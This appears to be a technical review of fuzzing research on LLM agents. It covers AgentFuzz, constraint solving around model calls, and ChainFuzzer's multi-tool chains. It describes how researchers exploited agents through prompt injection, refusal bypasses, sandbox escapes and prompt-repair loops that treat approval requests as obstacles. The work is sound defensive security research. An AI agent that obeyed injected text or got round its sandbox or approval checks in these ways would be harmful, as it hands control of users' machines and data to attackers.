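| Complete | 34 |
| Seed choice by distance, without the semantic score | 27 |
| Random seed choice | 26 |
| No rewriting of seeds | 25 |
| Generic attack prompts as seeds | 19 |

AgentFuzz's results depended most on the quality of its first requests, or seeds. Its original seeds exposed 25 flaws without any rewriting. When it started instead with payloads from web security scanners and LLMSmith's stock prompts, it found only 19, even though it could still rewrite them.

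Rewriting seems to help mainly when the fuzzer picks the right seeds to rewrite. Compared with no rewriting, the fuzzer found one more flaw when it chose seeds at random and nine more when it used the full scoring system. When it chose seeds by distance alone, it found 27 flaws, barely more than the 26 it found with random choice. The team did not test the semantic score without distance, so it is unclear whether distance adds anything to that score.

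Small differences in this table could be due to chance, because the paper gives only one count for each version and doesn't report how much the counts vary between runs. Other researchers can check this, since the public archive for *Make Agent Defeat Agent* contains the prototype and a list of the applications with their versions.

### What the time and recall figures measure

The team reports that AgentFuzz took an average of 121.8 minutes to discover a vulnerability, which it calls the time to exposure. This average is the total running time of 69.01 hours divided by 34 discoveries, so it includes the time spent on call sites where AgentFuzz found nothing. It doesn't measure how long AgentFuzz works on a particular flaw before finding it, since AgentFuzz gives up on a call site after five minutes.

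The total depends mostly on the time limit per site, since 828 sites at five minutes each come to 69.0 hours. If the team had allowed ten minutes per site and found the same flaws, the time to exposure would have roughly doubled.

The researchers picked 83 call sites at random from those where AgentFuzz had reported nothing and reviewed them by hand. At 78 of them, no prompt could influence what reached the sink. If the sample is typical, AgentFuzz spent about 62 of its 69 hours on such sites, and a quick way to discard them beforehand would make it much faster.

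Of the other five sites, four had strict checks that kept harmful input out, and one, in an agent called Devika, was a real vulnerability that AgentFuzz missed. Devika stores the attacker's text and passes it to the sink only during a second exchange. AgentFuzz tests one prompt at a time, so it cannot find flaws that take more than one prompt to trigger.

The paper gives AgentFuzz's recall, the share of real flaws that it finds, as 97 per cent, or 34 out of 35. But the team describes its reference list as the flaws that AgentFuzz and LLMSmith found between them, and LLMSmith found nothing that AgentFuzz had not. The 35th flaw is presumably the one that AgentFuzz missed in Devika. Because the list comes almost entirely from AgentFuzz's own discoveries, the tool's recall would look high however many flaws it missed.

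The random sample allows a fairer estimate of recall. AgentFuzz reported nothing at 794 sites, and one miss in the 83 sampled suggests about ten misses among all 794, which would put recall at about 78 per cent. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single miss. A 95 per cent confidence interval runs from one missed flaw to about 50, so recall could be anywhere from roughly 40 to 97 per cent, with the published figure at the very top of that range.

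The researchers also examined LLMSmith's 332 false reports and found no further vulnerabilities. AgentFuzz is therefore less likely to have missed many vulnerabilities involving the three functions that LLMSmith searches for, but this check doesn't cover database queries, web requests or templates. None of these estimates covers dangerous functions missing from AgentFuzz's list.

### Instructions in place of checks

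The marker that AgentFuzz sends is harmless, so a model is less likely to refuse it than a command that hands over control of the server. To test whether the flaws were exploitable, the Fudan team replaced the marker with harmful payloads and, where necessary, added known techniques for bypassing the model's refusals or escaping a restricted environment. Fourteen flaws needed prompt injection and five needed a sandbox escape, including two that needed both. The other 17, half of the total, needed neither.

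None of the request forgery or SQL injection flaws required prompt injection to exploit, probably because these attacks resemble normal use. Asking an agent to fetch an internal address looks much like asking it to fetch any other page, whereas asking it to run a system command looks suspicious. If so, a model's caution offers the least protection when a harmful request looks like an ordinary one.

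Liu, Zhang and colleagues observe that agent developers often use a prompt to forbid dangerous actions even where a check in the code would work. TaskWeaver, an agent that Microsoft maintains, uses a prompt to instruct its planner to reject any request that "contains potential security risks". The model must then decide what counts as a risk while reading text from a possible attacker. The researchers bypassed both this instruction and TaskWeaver's sandbox.

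The 34 flaws cannot show how often such instructions succeed, because AgentFuzz would have reported nothing at a site where the model refused even the marker. The hand-reviewed sample helps a little, since the four well-protected sites were all safe because of checks in the code rather than refusals by the model.

Liu and colleagues note in the LLMSmith study that many different prompts can lead a model to produce the same code, which makes it hard to block attacks by inspecting the prompts. A check in the application's code, just before the sink, only has to handle the resulting call. One of the four protected sites was in an agent called BiSheng, where a strict pattern let only certain numeric values reach `eval`. But such a check protects only one call, and AgentFuzz found seven flaws elsewhere in BiSheng, more than in any other application.

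The Fudan team recommends avoiding dangerous functions where possible. A calculator, for instance, can replace `eval` with a library that evaluates mathematical expressions. Where an agent has to run code, the team advises isolating that code and limiting its computing resources, or checking the input if isolation adds too much overhead. Even with isolation, some developers put the code-running tool in a container but leave vulnerable parsers outside it, and an attacker inside a container may still be able to steal the agent's key for the model service.

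Tool descriptions can still be useful as an extra defence. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) studies descriptions meant to make the model less likely to produce calls that trigger a flaw. Researchers at NVIDIA advise developers to assume that prompt injection will succeed, and to limit the damage with lists of permitted commands, isolated machines and human approval for sensitive actions. In their example, the guardrails of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, stopped a command-injection attack written directly into a GitHub issue. But the agent installed a Python package from a pull request, and harmful code hidden in the package ran during installation.

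## Solving path constraints when a language model sits on the path

If an ordinary program fails when 2y = 12, a constraint solver finds y = 6 and the tester types 6. In an LLM application, the tester types a sentence, the model generates an output from it, and the program's code checks that output. A solver can still find an output that would make the code fail, but not a sentence that would make the model produce it.

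### The problem stated exactly

Write one call to the model as

```
a = M(s, p, r)
```

where s is the system prompt, including the tool descriptions, p is the user's prompt, and r is the randomness the model uses when it samples words. The result a is the reply after parsing, for example a tool's name and its arguments. The code that follows takes the branch the tester wants only if a satisfies a path condition, φ(a). A solver that succeeds on this condition returns a value a* for which φ(a*) is true.

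But the tester controls p, not a, and so needs a prompt that makes the following probability reasonably high:

```
q(p) = probability, over r, that φ(M(s, p, r)) is true
```

If q(p) is 0.2, the program takes the branch in about one of every five runs, which is good enough for testing. Setting the model's temperature to 0, as in AgentFuzz's evaluation, removes most of the randomness and pushes q(p) towards 0 or 1, but it doesn't help the tester find a prompt whose q(p) is close to 1.

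A solver can handle 2y = 12 because the program contains the formula. M has no formula that a solver can use. The model's weights define M exactly, but as billions of arithmetic operations, and companies that sell access to a model usually keep the weights private.

If the solver shows that no value of a satisfies φ, and φ describes the code correctly, then no prompt can reach the branch, however the model behaves. If a satisfying value exists, there may still be no prompt that reaches the branch, so showing that it is reachable requires running the agent.

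Agents make this harder because they call the model repeatedly. A path that needs two particular tool calls puts conditions on two replies, and the tester has one prompt with which to influence both. (ChainFuzzer, which tests such sequences, also speaks of "constraints", but its constraints are in natural language and no logical solver handles them.)

### Three ways round the model call

Symbolic execution had a similar problem long before language models, with library functions whose source code is missing and with data that arrives over a network. Li, Meng and Duck (2025) list the usual responses in *Large Language Model powered Symbolic Execution*. The tester can write a stub, which is a simplified replacement for the function, or model its behaviour in some other way. Alternatively, the tool can use concretization, which means running the real function on actual values and continuing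 with the result.

Suppose the shop agent contains this code, and the tester wants to reach the archive search.

```
reply = model(system_prompt, question)
days = reply["days"]
if days > 365:
    search_archive(days)
```

The system prompt tells the model never to look back more than 90 days.

One option is to treat the reply as unconstrained. The variable `days` becomes a free symbol, and the solver immediately returns 366. This approach covers every value the model could produce, but also values that perhaps no prompt would ever produce. The solver has no constraint representing the 90-day instruction, so its answer may be a false alarm.

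The tester can add assumptions that limit the values the stub can return. If the application's code rejects any reply in which `days` is above 90, the tester can add that limit to the constraints, and the solver then reports that no value reaches the archive search. The sentence in the system prompt does not justify the same assumption, because a user may be able to get the model to ignore it.

The tester could instead replace the model call with a recorded reply. If the model once answered with `days` equal to 31, the tester can save that reply and run the rest of the program on it repeatedly without paying for another model call. Every path found this way is one that a real reply has taken. But the search loses other paths, because once `days` is just the number 31, the test `days > 365` produces no condition that the tool could negate. Chen, Hong and Yu (2026), in *Concolixir*, describe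 the same problem in ordinary Python, where an outside function accepts a value that the tool is tracking and returns a plain one, and call it symbolic downgrading. *Python Symbolic Execution with LLM-powered Code Generation* (2024) notes more generally that relying on concrete inputs can leave certain paths hard to reach.

The remaining option is to solve for the value and then search for a prompt that yields it. Here the tester would ask the agent how many orders went out late in the past 366 days and see whether it runs the archive search. If it does, the tester has a real input that anyone can try again. If it doesn't, the tester has learned little, because some other wording might trigger the search.

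### From a solved value to a new prompt

AgentFuzz takes the last of these routes, using its argument mutator. The document search that its developers have since patched makes a good worked example, because the vulnerable code is so short:

```
def similarity_search(self, content):
    if "source_doc" in content:
        return eval(content.split(':')[1])
```

Suppose the current seed is a request to search, with a permission check, for documents containing "Agent". The model picks the right tool and passes it the word "Agent". The condition fails, so the run never reaches `eval`. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* describes the mutator's next steps as follows.

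1. It compares the run with the control-flow path that should lead to the sink and finds the first condition that the run did not meet. Here that is the test for `source_doc`.
2. It starts concolic execution at the entry of the component that contains this condition, with each of the component's arguments as a symbol.
3. When execution reaches the unmet condition or the sink, the mutator passes the constraints it has collected to Z3.
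4. It works out which words of the prompt became the argument, replaces them with the solved value, and runs the agent on the new prompt.

For the document search, the constraints amount to

```
φ(content):  content contains "source_doc"
             and the second piece of content, split at colons, equals v
```

where v is whatever text the tester wants to deliver to `eval`. Meeting the `if` condition alone would not be enough. Without a colon, the split yields a single piece, and Python raises an error when the code asks for a second one, before `eval` runs. The string `source_doc:test` meets both constraints, with v equal to `test`. So does `x:test:source_doc`, and Z3 has no reason to prefer the version that looks more like something a person would search for.

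If a tool has several arguments, AgentFuzz first lets only one vary and keeps the others at their values from the run. It lets more vary only if the solver finds no solution. It also gives Z3 a description of common Python string operations such as `split` and `startswith`, because conditions in agents often involve strings.

To find the words to replace, AgentFuzz looks for the longest common substring, the longest unbroken run of characters that occurs in both the prompt and the argument. In the example this is "Agent", so the new prompt is a request for documents containing `source_doc:test`. If the model copies that string into the tool call, the text after the colon reaches `eval`. AgentFuzz then uses the same matching to replace `test` with its harmless marker, but leaves `source_doc:` unchanged because the constraints depend on it.

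The language model plays no part in steps 2 and 3. AgentFuzz takes the tool's argument from a recorded reply and treats it as an unconstrained value. It does not check whether a real prompt can produce the solved string until it runs the agent again.

### When the model does not copy

The reasoning behind the last step is that a prompt for a particular task usually consists of an action and some data. The model interprets the action and hands the data to a tool. If p(d) is the prompt with the data d in it, the mutator assumes that

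```
if  M(s, p(d), r)   passes d to the tool,
then M(s, p(a*), r) passes a* to the same tool
```

This assumes that the model will copy the new text exactly and that the new text won't change its choice of tool. Either assumption can fail. A request to find documents about `source_doc:test` reads less like an ordinary search than the seed did, so the model may call a different tool or respond with a clarifying question.

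It is reasonable to assume that the model will copy a web address, a file name, an order number or a phrase in quotation marks, because altering any of these would spoil the user's request. The assumption is much less reasonable when the model rewords what it receives. Suppose a user types "Find documents about late deliveries" and the model passes the search tool the words "overdue shipments". The longest string that the prompt and the argument share is "ments", which ends both "documents" and "shipments". Plain substring matching would replace those letters in the prompt with the solved value, leaving "docu" in front of it.

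Partial copying causes smaller errors. Suppose a user asks about "late deliveries to Leeds" and the model searches for "late deliveries Leeds". The match covers only the first two words, so after the replacement the model may pass the tool the solved string with "Leeds" still attached. This is harmless if the argument only has to contain `source_doc`, but `eval` would receive `test Leeds` and report a syntax error.

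When a model summarises its input, there may be no word in the input that can be replaced to change the output predictably. For example, an agent might read a 300-word complaint and search for the customer's problem using a three-word summary. The summary might keep a word from the complaint, but if that word were replaced, the new one might not appear in the summary.

Encoding also breaks the link. The model may turn "last March" into a pair of dates, or "two thousand" into 2000. In the shop agent, it writes an entire SQL query. It may copy a place name from the manager's question unchanged, but it composes the rest. If the path condition requires the query to contain a second statement, no words in the question correspond to that statement.

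Matching can pick the wrong text even when the model copies an argument exactly from the prompt. If a prompt asks the model to use Elasticsearch to find documents about Elasticsearch, the argument matches the prompt in two places. Replacing the first match would remove the word that led the model to the right tool.

AgentFuzz can recover from some of these failures, since it runs every new prompt and can go back to rewording the request. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* does not report how often replaced text reached the tool unchanged. A tester could easily measure this by putting a few dozen random strings into the data part of a prompt and counting how many reach the tool intact. If few do, most of a solver's answers would probably be altered too, and the tester would do better to spend the time on rewording.

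### What the solver cannot handle

The solver fails on some conditions before the search for a prompt begins. In BiSheng, for example, a strict and complex regular expression guards an `eval` call. AgentFuzz could not solve for a matching string, so it never reached that sink.

When a solver gives up, it has not shown that no solution exists. If Z3 had proved that no harmful string fits BiSheng's pattern, the call would be safe against every prompt. Z3 produced no such proof, and researchers judged the call safe by reading the code. A developer who sees only that the fuzzer reported nothing cannot tell whether the check is sound or merely too complicated for the solver.

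The solver's weakness did not cause AgentFuzz to miss any flaws at the four protected sites in the team's hand-reviewed sample. But four sites are weak evidence about other agents, where a check may be both complicated and wrong.

Chen and colleagues add JSON parsing, base64 decoding and hash computations to the operations that solvers often cannot model. JSON parsing is a particular problem for agents because many models return their tool calls as JSON. AgentFuzz mostly avoids this problem by starting concolic execution inside the component that contains the failed condition, after any parsing has finished. But its constraints then omit any checks the program made earlier, so a solved value could satisfy the component's code and still fail one of those checks.

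Indirect calls can leave parts of a path out of AgentFuzz's map of the program. AgentFuzz cannot find the first unmet condition in those parts, so the solver has no condition to solve and only rewording remains. The method can still work in some of these cases, such as the document search, which also sits behind an indirect call. Once the wording has led the model to the right tool, the run enters code that AgentFuzz can analyse.

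The Python tools are not very mature either. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines two. CrossHair needs a declared type for every function argument, which real projects often omit, and it treats types it cannot handle as integers or strings. PyExSMT cannot handle calls to outside functions, classes or exceptions. Most earlier work on combining fuzzing with concolic execution dealt with compiled programs, so the AgentFuzz team had to build its own engine on top of an existing Python framework.

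### How much the solver contributed

It is unclear how many of the 34 flaws AgentFuzz found depended on constraint solving. It found 25 with mutation switched off, but that test removed both mutators. No test removed only the argument mutator, which does the constraint solving, so the solver could account for anywhere from none to all of the nine lost flaws.

It is also unclear how much time concolic execution takes. Mutation took about 39 of the 69 hours of running time, or 56 per cent. The team gives concolic execution as one reason mutation took so long, but says the main delay overall was waiting for the agents to exchange messages with their models.

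Other researchers could settle this with the published prototype, by disabling only the argument mutator or by counting how many of the successful prompts contain a solved value. A more interesting comparison would keep the mutator and remove Z3. In the document search, the required string appears in the source code, and AgentFuzz already shows a language model the condition closest to the sink. A model that can read `if "source_doc" in content` could probably also write a request containing `source_doc`.

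### Language models that help or replace the solver

Several teams have tried this kind of substitution on programs that contain no model call. Their work addresses the first half of the problem, finding a value that satisfies φ.

Concolixir relies mainly on the solver. When the solver fails on a constraint, or when new inputs stop reaching new lines, a language model uses the source code to propose concrete inputs. The tool runs each one and observes which lines it reaches, so it does not need to assume that the proposals work. If an input gets past an obstacle such as a regular expression, the solver can resume on the branches behind it.

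Chen and colleagues measured the share of lines each method reached, averaged over ten trials. The middle column shows the share reached by the model's initial suggestions, without any solving.

| Code under test | Solver only | Model's suggestions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 functions from six Python libraries | 57.0% | 61.9% | 72.2% |
| 75 functions from two more libraries | 61.7% | 77.3% | 78.7% |
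| One function that extracts data with regular expressions | 31.6% | 100% | 100% |
| One function that decodes base64 | 54.5% | 75.5% | 84.5% |
| One function that classifies body mass index | 100% | 78.9% | 86.7% |

The combination did clearly better than either part on the first set. On the second, the model's suggestions alone came within 1.4 points of the combination, so the solver added little. On the numerical function, the solver worked well alone, and adding the suggestions made its results worse. The experiments took 1,190 runs and cost $1.63 with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

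This kind of help would get AgentFuzz past some of its obstacles but would not necessarily lead it to more vulnerabilities. At the BiSheng call, a model could read the pattern and propose a number that matches it, but the number would do no harm when it reached `eval`. AgentFuzz would then try its marker, and the pattern would reject it. The tool would still report no flaw, but the developer would now know that AgentFuzz had actually tried to get past the check.

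*NEUROTESTGEN* (Zhang, Pham and colleagues, 2026), which generates tests for Java, divides the work differently. It sends paths that involve only numbers to Z3, and paths that depend on objects, library calls or complex string operations to a language model. The second kind made up 81 per cent of the 7,406 paths in its benchmark. The proportion may well be higher in an agent's tools, which mostly handle text.

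The NeuroTestGen results also suggest that combining a language model with a solver helps less as models improve. The baseline, Panta, shows a language model the paths that tests have not yet covered but does not solve their constraints. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, NeuroTestGen raised line coverage from Panta's 70.9 per cent to 75.9 per cent. With the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, it raised coverage from 91.7 to 92.9 per cent. The second gain is smaller partly because there was less room for improvement, and the two systems differ in more than their use of a solver.

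Wang and colleagues left out the solver and gave language models a complete execution path through a Python program, asking for an input that would follow it exactly. The 509 paths had an average of 103 branch statements. The best model, o4-mini, succeeded on 65.6 per cent of them. On paths with more than 50 branches, even the strongest models mostly stayed below 40 per cent. On paths with fewer than ten branches, models without special training in reasoning did about as well as those with it.

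These models are now well behind the best available, and the task was stricter than fuzzing requires, because a fuzzer's input can take any route to the sink. The condition in the document search involves a single branch. For checks of that size, a language model is probably an adequate substitute for Z3, especially since a wrong guess requires only one more run.

Listing all the paths through a program is a separate task, and a language model may be a poor choice for it. Feng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Symbolic Execution Output Like KLEE?*, trained GPT-4o on the output of KLEE, a symbolic execution tool for C. The model gave the right number of paths for only four of 20 short programs it had not seen before, though this was a small test of an old model.

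Replacing the solver also gives up its one guarantee, which is that when Z3 reports that no input exists for a path, every prompt has been ruled out. Li and colleagues' tool AutoExe uses a language model instead of the solver and presents each path to the model as ordinary code. This lets the tool handle loops, outside libraries and complicated data structures that are hard to translate into logic. Li and colleagues describe the model as an approximate oracle, meaning that its answers are sometimes wrong. The tester can check an input that the model proposes by running it, but can't check the model's answer this way when it reports that no input exists.

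### Solving through the model itself

A more ambitious approach would treat the model as part of the program and solve the path constraints through it, from the tool call back to the prompt. The closest work does this for image classifiers. In *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness*, Hong, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested small transformers, which have the same basic architecture as large language models, and two networks of an older type. The goal was to make the classifier label an image differently by changing one value in the image.

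Rewriting the transformer's attention computation as plain Python, with loops, lists and ordinary conditions, let a concolic testing tool follow it. The arithmetic has far more branches than the solver has time to explore, so the tool first tries to reverse those connected to the neurons that most affect the current label. On a two-layer transformer, this ordering raised the success rate from 56 to 60 per cent and cut the median time for an attack by about half.

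Attention turns scores into weights with softmax, which uses exponentials. The solver could not handle exponentials of a symbol, so the tool replaces the symbol with its value from the current run. This is the same compromise as replacing a model's reply with a recorded one, but for a single step of the arithmetic. The substitution makes the constraints approximate, so the team checked every candidate on the original network.

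The method succeeded on 60 per cent of 500 pairs of a model and an image, with 15 minutes for each pair, compared with 15 per cent for an evolutionary search that used only the network's outputs. This shows that a solver can handle the constraints from a small transformer, but not that it beats attacks based on the network's gradients, which also use information from inside the network.

Solving for a prompt would be harder. The solver had one unknown, a number between 0 and 1, and the rest of the image was fixed. A prompt is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^94 possible prompts of just 20 tokens. The classifier also produces its label in one pass, whereas a language model generates a tool call one token at a time, using each token to compute the next. For a tool call of 40 tokens, the constraints would have to cover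 40 passes through a network far larger than those Hong and colleagues tested.

Nearly everything a language model computes is in floating-point numbers, the rounded decimals that computers use. Bailey and Nicholas (2025) point out in *Symbolic Execution in Practice* that solvers have difficulty with these numbers and that many fall back on approximations.

Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, gives a more precise reason to expect trouble. He studies how far the output of a single attention head can move in a chosen direction when the token vectors vary within given limits. An attention head is the part of a transformer that sets how much each token draws on the others, by comparing a "query" vector from one token with a "key" vector from each token it attends to. If the query can vary and each token can move anywhere within a box, the problem is NP-hard with as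 few as two tokens, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. The difficulty comes from multiplying a varying query by varying keys, not from softmax.

NP-hardness describes the worst case, and solvers often handle NP-hard problems in practice. Ataei also proves that the problem is tractable when the query is fixed or when each token comes from a short list of substitutes. The second case resembles prompt editing, where a tester might try five alternatives for each of ten words, but the result covers only one attention head. Even GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, has 144 heads in 12 successive layers. After the first layer, the vector at a given position can depend on every substitution at or before that position, so five options per word can become as many as 5^10, or nearly ten million, combinations.

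Ataei tested his bounds on all the attention heads of GPT-2 small, but only one head at a time and with small changes to its input vectors. Such changes rarely correspond to replacing one word with another. Both his method and that of Hong and colleagues require the network's weights, which a tester doesn't have if the agent under test calls a commercial model over the internet.

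## Fuzzing chains of tool calls

Suppose an agent has four tools, which search the web, download a page or file, write text to a file in the agent's workspace, and run a script from that workspace. A user asks the agent to convert a spreadsheet to another format. The agent searches for a script that does this, downloads it, saves it and runs it. Each call is a reasonable step towards what the user wanted, but the agent has run a stranger's code on the user's machine.

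A tester who checks these tools separately will probably find nothing wrong. A search tool should return pages written by strangers, and a file writer should save whatever text it receives. The script runner will also pass if the tester assumes that every file in the workspace comes from the agent's owner. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes the general problem as a sequence of individually authorised calls whose combined permissions exceed what any single policy was meant to grant.

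AgentFuzz would have difficulty planning such a sequence. It traces function calls backwards from a sink, but the file writer never calls the script runner and is connected to it only through a file on disk.

A tester cannot try every sequence of tool calls, since an agent with 50 tools has 6.25 million possible sequences of four calls. *ToFu* (2026) presents a fuzzer that tests tools one interface at a time, and leaves the problem of finding useful sequences in large tool collections to future work.

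ChainFuzzer, presented by Wu and colleagues in March 2026, narrows the search by identifying which tools can pass data to which others. It then writes prompts that make the agent call those tools in order, and checks whether harmful content gets from the start of the chain to a dangerous function at the end.

### Finding chains worth testing

ChainFuzzer reads the application's source code and looks for the same five kinds of flaw that AgentFuzz found. It labels a tool a "sink tool" only if the tool's input can affect the argument of a dangerous call, so a tool that always runs the same command does not qualify.

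From each sink tool, ChainFuzzer works backwards using two rules:

- Two tools have a direct link if the output of one contains something that the other takes as input. A search tool that returns web addresses, for example, links to a downloader that takes an address.
- Two tools have an indirect link if one can save content to a file or database and the other can later read or execute it. This rule connects the file writer to the script runner.

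The rules produce many useless chains because so many tools accept and return text. A language model therefore reads each chain and discards those that no realistic task would need. Wu and colleagues give the example of a tool that summarises a document followed by a tool that creates a database index.

This filter makes sense when the user is innocent. An attacker who writes the prompt can ask for an odd sequence of steps without a good reason, so some of the discarded chains may be exploitable.

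The team checked 200 of the remaining chains by hand, ten from each application. Of their 740 links, 714 (96.49 per cent) matched a real flow of data in the code. In 183 of the 200 chains (91.50 per cent), every link was correct. The chains averaged 3.7 links, so a typical one involved four or five tools. These figures measure precision, and the number of real chains the rules or filter missed is unknown.

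### Repairing the prompt

For each chain, a language model writes a request that asks for the steps in order as part of a plausible task. Agents often fail to follow this first version, so ChainFuzzer repairs it in a loop.

1. It runs the agent and records the model's reasoning, each tool call with its arguments and result, and any error.
2. A language model compares this trajectory with the intended chain and lists what went wrong. Perhaps a file did not exist yet, a later step ignored an earlier result, or the agent stopped to ask for permission.
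3. A language model edits the prompt around the point of failure and keeps as much as possible of the part that worked.
4. The loop ends when the agent has followed the whole chain five times in a row, or when the budget runs out.

For example, if the agent tried to run the spreadsheet script before saving it, the edit would add an explicit instruction to save it first.

Wu and colleagues tested the repair on the same 200 chains, running each prompt ten times. Agents completed the intended chain in 27.05 per cent of runs before repair and 95.45 per cent after. The share of prompts that worked five times out of five rose from 9.5 to 92.5 per cent, though a prompt that passes this test may still fail occasionally.

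The repaired prompts spell out what the agent should do, so the 95 per cent figure mostly measures how reliably an agent follows detailed instructions from its user. Ordinary requests may trigger the same chain of tool calls much less often. This matters when the attacker controls only a web page, because the attack then cannot start until a user makes a suitable request.

The repair loop also treats a request for the user's approval as an obstacle. In a real application, that request might be the safeguard that stops the attack.

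### What counts as a hit

Once a prompt is stable, ChainFuzzer inserts harmful test content at the earliest point where untrusted data could enter the chain. This point may be the user's message, or a web page, file or database record that a tool reads. If both are plausible, it tests both. A separate oracle for each kind of sink then checks whether the attack worked.

| What the last tool does | What ChainFuzzer requires before reporting a flaw |
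|---|---|
| Runs a system command | The test content influences the command's arguments |
| Runs code | The test content influences the code, and the expected effect occurs |
| Contacts a web address | The test content influences the address, and the address leads to an internal target |
| Queries a database | The test content influences the query, and there is a sign of injection, such as extra rows |
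| Fills in a page template | The test content influences the template, and the effect appears in the output |

The oracle for system commands is the loosest, because it requires no visible effect. Command injection is also the most common flaw in the results.

Varying the test content raised the share of attempts that triggered a flaw from 18.2 to 88.6 per cent, despite the model's refusals. The team measured this on 100 vulnerabilities that ChainFuzzer had already confirmed, so 88.6 per cent is not the chance of success on an untested chain.

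### The results on twenty applications

Wu and colleagues chose 20 open-source applications that could combine several tools and had at least 2,000 GitHub stars. The applications all used GPT-5.1, while ChainFuzzer used the older GPT-4o.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Tools in the applications | 998 |
| Sink tools | 199 |
| Candidate chains | 2,388 |
| Stable prompts | 2,213 |
| Reported vulnerabilities | 365 |
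| Reported vulnerabilities that need several tools | 302 |

The reports covered 19 of the 20 applications. About one stable prompt in six led to a reported vulnerability.

ChainFuzzer's whole run took 68 hours and used 236,000 tool calls and 120.8 million tokens, or about 330,000 tokens per vulnerability. This is similar to AgentFuzz's figure of roughly 400,000, calculated from its published averages. ChainFuzzer's total may be incomplete, however, because it comes to only about 500 tokens per tool call, which is very low for agents that typically send their model a description of every available tool.

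The team also ran ChainFuzzer with one part removed at a time.

| Version | Vulnerabilities found | Kinds of sink covered |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 365 | 5 |
| No variation of the test content | 132 | 5 |
| No prompt repair | 96 | 4 |
| No chain extraction | 63 | 3 |

The last row is less informative than it looks, because the version that cannot build chains found 63 vulnerabilities, which is exactly the number of single-tool vulnerabilities that ChainFuzzer reported. The result for prompt repair is better evidence. Without repair, ChainFuzzer found 26 per cent of the vulnerabilities, which fits the separate finding that unrepaired prompts completed their chains in 27 per cent of runs.

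The total also depends on which reports count as the same flaw. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) advise considering whether vulnerabilities can be fixed independently when deciding whether to count them separately. ChainFuzzer's 365 reports end in 199 sink tools, so at least 166 of them end in a tool that another report already covers. If one check in the script runner would block three chains, it would be reasonable to count them as one vulnerability. But a single tool can contain several dangerous calls that need separate fixes, so the total could still exceed 199.

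### When the attacker is the user

The larger dispute is about which reports describe vulnerabilities. In 225 of the 365 reports (62 per cent), the harmful content came from the user.

| Kind of flaw | Content from the user | Content from outside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 82 | 39 | 121 |
| Server-side request forgery | 44 | 53 | 97 |
| Code injection | 53 | 26 | 79 |
| SQL injection | 29 | 16 | 45 |
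| Template injection | 17 | 6 | 23 |
| Total | 225 | 140 | 365 |

Like AgentFuzz's rule, ChainFuzzer's oracle for code is poorly suited to agents that are meant to run their users' code. Suppose a user asks such an agent to run some Python. If the agent runs on the user's own laptop, there is no flaw, because the user could have run the same code from a terminal. If it runs unprotected on a company's server next to other customers' data, the user has broken in. If the company runs each customer's code in a sealed environment, the feature is working as designed. The oracle would report a flaw in all three cases, because it has no information about who is allowed to do what.

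Several developers of such software have said what they count as a vulnerability. OpenClaw, a personal assistant that can run commands and send messages, is one of the 20 applications. Under OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, everyone who can message an agent shares its authority to use tools, and users who don't trust each other need separate installations. By default, the assistant can run commands on its host without asking for approval, which the project calls "not a vulnerability by itself". Langflow, another of the 20, lets people build applications in a visual editor. Its *Security* page describes the editor as a platform for executing code and warns that Langflow does not isolate users who share a running copy.

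Getting a hosted agent to run code doesn't necessarily count as a vulnerability. OpenAI's security bug bounty excludes code that runs inside its Python sandbox, because running that code is an intended feature. A researcher has to show that the code ran outside the sandbox.

Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar exclusion in *VIPER-MCP*. They scanned 39,884 repositories of MCP servers, which supply tools to agents, and did not count tools designed to run arbitrary commands. They still confirmed 106 vulnerabilities by running attacks from start to finish, and 67 of these had received CVE identifiers by publication. In one, a tool for writing files put the destination path into a system command without checking it. A file path should not be able to run commands, so this is a vulnerability even under a strict definition.

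### The case for counting them

Wu and colleagues include malicious users in their threat model because people often reach agents over a network. Such a user steers a remote agent through an unsafe series of steps. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* relies on a similar threat, in which an attacker takes over the whole agent remotely. Users who are allowed to chat with a hosted agent are not normally allowed to control the server. OpenClaw warns that malicious users can manipulate an agent into unintended actions through the messages they write.

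The argument is strongest for chains. A developer who adds a tool for running any Python code presumably knows what it does, but one who adds a file writer and a tool for running scripts from a folder may never have noticed that together they let any user run any code. The objection about intended powers therefore applies most clearly to agents with a general code runner, and much less to agents whose tools are all limited. Wu and colleagues' totals don't separate these two kinds of agent.

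The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability includes conditions that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". This can apply to software that is supposed to run code, such as Langflow. IBM's *Security Bulletin* describes a Langflow setting that should let only administrators add custom code. One part of the program didn't enforce the setting, so an ordinary logged-in user could violate this explicit policy by running Python on the server.

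In the other case, an assistant in Langflow ran model-written code while validating it. GitHub's *Langflow has Authenticated Code Execution in Agentic Assistant Validation* (2026) treats this as a vulnerability because someone who could influence the model's output could run code on the server. The policy here was implicit, since people would expect validation to check the code without running it.

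Reviewers also draw this distinction between tools in the same framework. In 2024, the bug bounty platform huntr marked a report of request forgery through LangChain's web request tools as "not applicable". The same person's report of request forgery in LangChain's web research retriever earned $125 and a CVE identifier. The listing doesn't include reasons, but a tool for making web requests is supposed to contact whatever address it receives, while a research tool has a narrower job.

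Documentation can also affect whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability. Under the CVE rules, the organisations that assign identifiers should count a default setting as a vulnerability if it makes the software behave in a surprising way, but may decline to if the setting is well documented and widely known. A project could therefore keep a flaw from being counted by adding a warning to its security page, without changing the code.

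### Content from outside

The 140 reports that begin with outside content are harder to dismiss, because whoever wrote that content has no authority over the agent. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a separate bounty programme for attacks in which a third party's text hijacks a user's agent, if the attack causes harm and works at least half the time.

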